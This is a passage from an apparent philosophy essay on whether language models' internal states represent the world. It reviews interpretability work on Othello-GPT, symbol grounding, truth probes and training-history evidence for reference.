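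F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

generates all these orbits. To see whether the network had come to rely on anything like it, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the forces, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. The formula made no physical sense, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They also returned to Othello. When they trained such networks further to output the board, the reconstructed boards often had the wrong discs on them but allowed the right next moves.

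These findings are a serious problem for the argument that a model that predicts well must represent the process that produced its data. They are a smaller problem for the claim that its states are about something, because a representation can be incomplete or wrong and still be about its object. Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets without a law of gravity, but he was certainly talking about planets. A Londoner whose mental map has the Thames running straight has a false belief about the Thames. Calling the network's streets "non-existent" already assumes that it has a map of Manhattan. If it has no such map, it has only a set of habits that usually produce legal turns.

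The Othello result does more to narrow down what the states might be about. If two positions permit the same moves, a network trained only to predict legal moves predicts no better at that point by distinguishing them, though the difference may matter a few moves later. So some of its states may be about which moves are legal rather than where the discs are. This is the same choice as the one between "food" and "small, dark, moving thing", but here researchers can test it experimentally.

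### From a scene description to a word

Shuyu Wu, Ziqiao Ma and colleagues looked for grounding itself in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025). They used transcripts of parents talking with small children, which included the transcriber's notes on what was happening. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for scene descriptions and one for speech. The model therefore started with no information connecting the "book" in "child picks up book" to the "book" in "Do you want the book?"

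They measured how much a matching scene helps the model to predict the spoken word w:

gain(w) = −log P(w | scene without it) + log P(w | scene with it)

The gain grew during training, and how often the two tokens occurred together did not fully explain it. The researchers traced the effect to attention heads in the middle layers, which collect information from the scene tokens and pass it to the position where the model predicts the next word. Disabling these heads made the model worse at predicting the right word. The same mechanism appeared when pictures replaced the scene descriptions. It also appeared in a state-space model, a different type of network, but not in an LSTM, an older type.

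This careful study goes beyond correlation to show how a model connects one kind of input to another. It doesn't establish that the connection is reference to the world, because the "scene" is a transcriber's note. If the transcriber writes "book" when the child has picked up a box, the heads will still pass on "book". In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, the study shows relational grounding, a link between two sets of tokens. With pictures, the link is closer to sensorimotor grounding, but the octopus with a sensorigraph in their thought experiment could also form such links.

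Even so, the mechanism matters to anyone who thinks reference can pass along a chain. The study identifies the parts of the model that would have to connect the transcriber's "book" to the book on the floor if the word is about that book.

### Does a truth probe track the truth?

The most direct way to test whether an internal state is about the world or about what people say is to look at cases where people are wrong. Several groups have trained probes to distinguish a model's activations on true statements from those on false ones. Whether such a probe responds to truth depends heavily on which statements the researchers use.

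| Statement | True? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| You can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon | No | Yes |
| Napoleon was about average height for his time | Yes | No |

A probe that works on the first two rows might be detecting either truth or popularity. Only statements like those in the last two rows can distinguish the two, and most test sets contain few of them.

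In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in Llama models that separated simple true statements from false ones. Pushing activations along such a direction could make a model treat a false statement as true. They also showed that the directions did not just measure how probable a sentence is. In their set of negated sentences about cities, the true ones tended to be less probable than the false ones, and a probe could still sort them. But the directions could still track what most people agree with rather than what is true, because nearly everyone agrees with the true negated sentences too.

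TruthfulQA comes much closer. Its 817 questions were chosen because many people get them wrong through a popular misconception. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li, Oam Patel and colleagues trained a probe on a single attention head of a small Llama model, and it separated true answers to these questions from false ones about 83% of the time. When they shifted the activations of the most informative heads of a related model, Alpaca, in the "true" direction, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This is probably the strongest positive result on the question, because the model already had information that contradicted the popular answer but mostly didn't use it when answering.

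It has a weak point, however. In January 2025, Alex Turner, Mark Kurzeja and colleagues showed that a few simple rules could pick the right answer in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA 79.6% of the time without using the question. True answers to questions about myths have a recognisable style. For example, they often say that nothing in particular will happen. A probe could learn that style, and a model pushed towards it would then debunk more claims, which would usually be correct on a test made up of myths.

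Other results are more plainly negative. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed in 2022 to find a model's knowledge without any labels, by looking for a direction that treats a statement x and its negation x̄ consistently. Their method minimises

[p(x) − (1 − p(x̄))]² + min{p(x), p(x̄)}²

The first part requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages the answer "50% each". But popular belief can satisfy both parts as well as truth does. If p(x) is 1 and p(x̄) is 0 whenever most people believe x, the expression is zero. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues gave a model film reviews and added what a character called Alice thought of each one. The method then tended to recover Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

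Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that probes which did well on plain statements failed on their negations. Lennart Bürger and colleagues seemed to solve this in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found two relevant directions, only one of which is reversed by negation, and reached 94% accuracy by using both. But *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that the separation between true and false statements breaks down as the wording becomes less like the model's training data. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in January 2026 that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This mainly affected statements related to the conversation, and general knowledge was mostly stable.

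The last finding seems to count against the idea that these directions track truth, since facts don't change when a chatbot starts playing a role. A state that tracked what would be said in *this* conversation would behave that way. But a person persuaded of a falsehood also comes to represent it as true, and we conclude only that she is now mistaken. Models seem to have states that track something better than the most common sentence, but nobody has shown that they track the truth rather than, for example, what a well-informed writer would say.

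For a text-only model, the truth about cities or emperors can hardly be separated from what well-informed writers believe. If every such writer were wrong about Napoleon's height, nothing in the text would reveal it. The two can differ when the model works out something that nobody has written down, such as the product of two long numbers or the fault it called Vessock. A state that tracked the overlap between the two server jobs before any engineer had noticed it would not be tracking anyone's opinion. It could still be tracking the logs rather than the jobs, but a researcher could investigate that by giving the model logs from a server with a faulty clock.

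### One body of evidence, several theories

Goldstein and Levinstein think findings like these already justify the claim that language models represent the world. They take five conditions from several theories of representation and argue that models meet all of them.

| Condition on representation | Main evidence | System |
|---|---|---|
| States carry information | Probes recover the board | Othello-GPT |
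| States cause behaviour | Edits to the board change the moves | Othello-GPT |
| States take part in recognisable reasoning | The network adds numbers by a general method | A small network trained on arithmetic |
| States share the structure of what they represent | Colour and direction words have the right relations | GPT-3 and other text models |
| Selection shaped the states | Training keeps whatever reduces error | All trained models |

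In a 2023 study, Nanda and colleagues trained a network on addition that wraps around, as on a clock face where 9 + 5 gives 2. At first the network memorised the examples and failed on new ones. After much more training, it placed the numbers around a circle, added them as rotations, and got new sums right. Goldstein and Levinstein use this result, along with Othello-GPT's success on the opening that Li and colleagues had withheld from its training data, to answer the objection that models only memorise.

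The strategy is attractive because it draws on both causal and structural evidence, so a sceptic can no longer dismiss the evidence just by preferring a causal theory of representation to a structural one, or the reverse.

But the evidence in the table comes from different systems, so it doesn't show that any one state meets all five conditions. A theory that combines several of them, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's does, requires the *same* state to carry the information and to exist because it carries it. Most of the conditions are also necessary rather than sufficient. Goldstein and Levinstein say that shared structure may not settle what a state refers to, and they find it unclear whether the octopus represents a catapult. Training certainly selects, but their point about selection is general, and a sceptic like Cojocariu will ask what training selected this particular state to track.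 The argument therefore works better as a defence against several objections at once than as proof that a chatbot's state for Canberra is about Canberra.

Training kept Othello-GPT's internal board states because they led to predictions of legal moves, and the edits to those states show that the model uses them. Anyone who accepts a theory that bases intentionality on this kind of selection and use, and who counts a position in a game as something to refer to, has good reason to say that the network has genuine intentionality towards that position.

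### What the activations leave open

The claim that the network represents discs on a board goes beyond the results of probing and editing it. Suppose people had lettered and numbered Othello boards from the opposite corner, so that the square we call D3 was E6. The opening position and the rules look the same after a half turn, so the same games would be legal and a training set could contain the same tokens. The network would have the same weights, and every probe and edit would give the same result. Yet the state that we label "E6" would concern a different square. Li and colleagues chose that label using their knowledge of how people write down Othello moves.

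The experimenter's choice of labels also affects the results. With "black" and "white", the linear probe seemed to show that there was no simple representation, but with "mine" and "yours" it was nearly perfect. Researchers can only compare labels this way if they can construct a case where the labels make different predictions. If the best sources are right about every test statement, a "truth" probe is also a "best sources" probe, and editing the activation changes both readings at once.

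Harding acknowledges a related limit of her framework. Whether a model uses information, and whether it has made an error, depends on a task that the researcher specifies. She deliberately set it up this way to put the grounding problem aside. Her examples are mostly about grammar, where the property belongs to the sentence, so there is no question of how the model could have access to it. She notes that a property of the world, such as which city is a capital, requires something more, for instance a task that involves the world regardless of how anyone interprets it.

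In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee counts findings such as activations that respond to particular entities as only indirect evidence of a derivative kind of reference. In a well-known example from 2024, Anthropic found a pattern in one of its Claude models that became active at mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought the bridge into nearly every answer and claimed to be the bridge. The experiment leaves little doubt that the pattern controls talk about the bridge. But whether the pattern is about the bridge in San Francisco depends on where it came from, which amplifying it can't reveal.

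The twin models from Earth and Twin Earth have the same activations and replies, so a probe trained on one would work on the other without adjustment. If a model's history helps determine the content of its states, no measurement of the finished network can reveal what that history contributes.

Developers can keep a record of how a model was trained, which nobody did while natural selection shaped the frog's eye. They can save the training text, the ratings and copies of the network at every stage. Researchers could in principle find when in training a state for Canberra first influenced the model's answers, remove the examples that seem responsible, and train the model again to see whether the state still develops. The result would be evidence about what training selected the state for, and for a theory that ties content to selection, it would be more relevant than the results of any probe.
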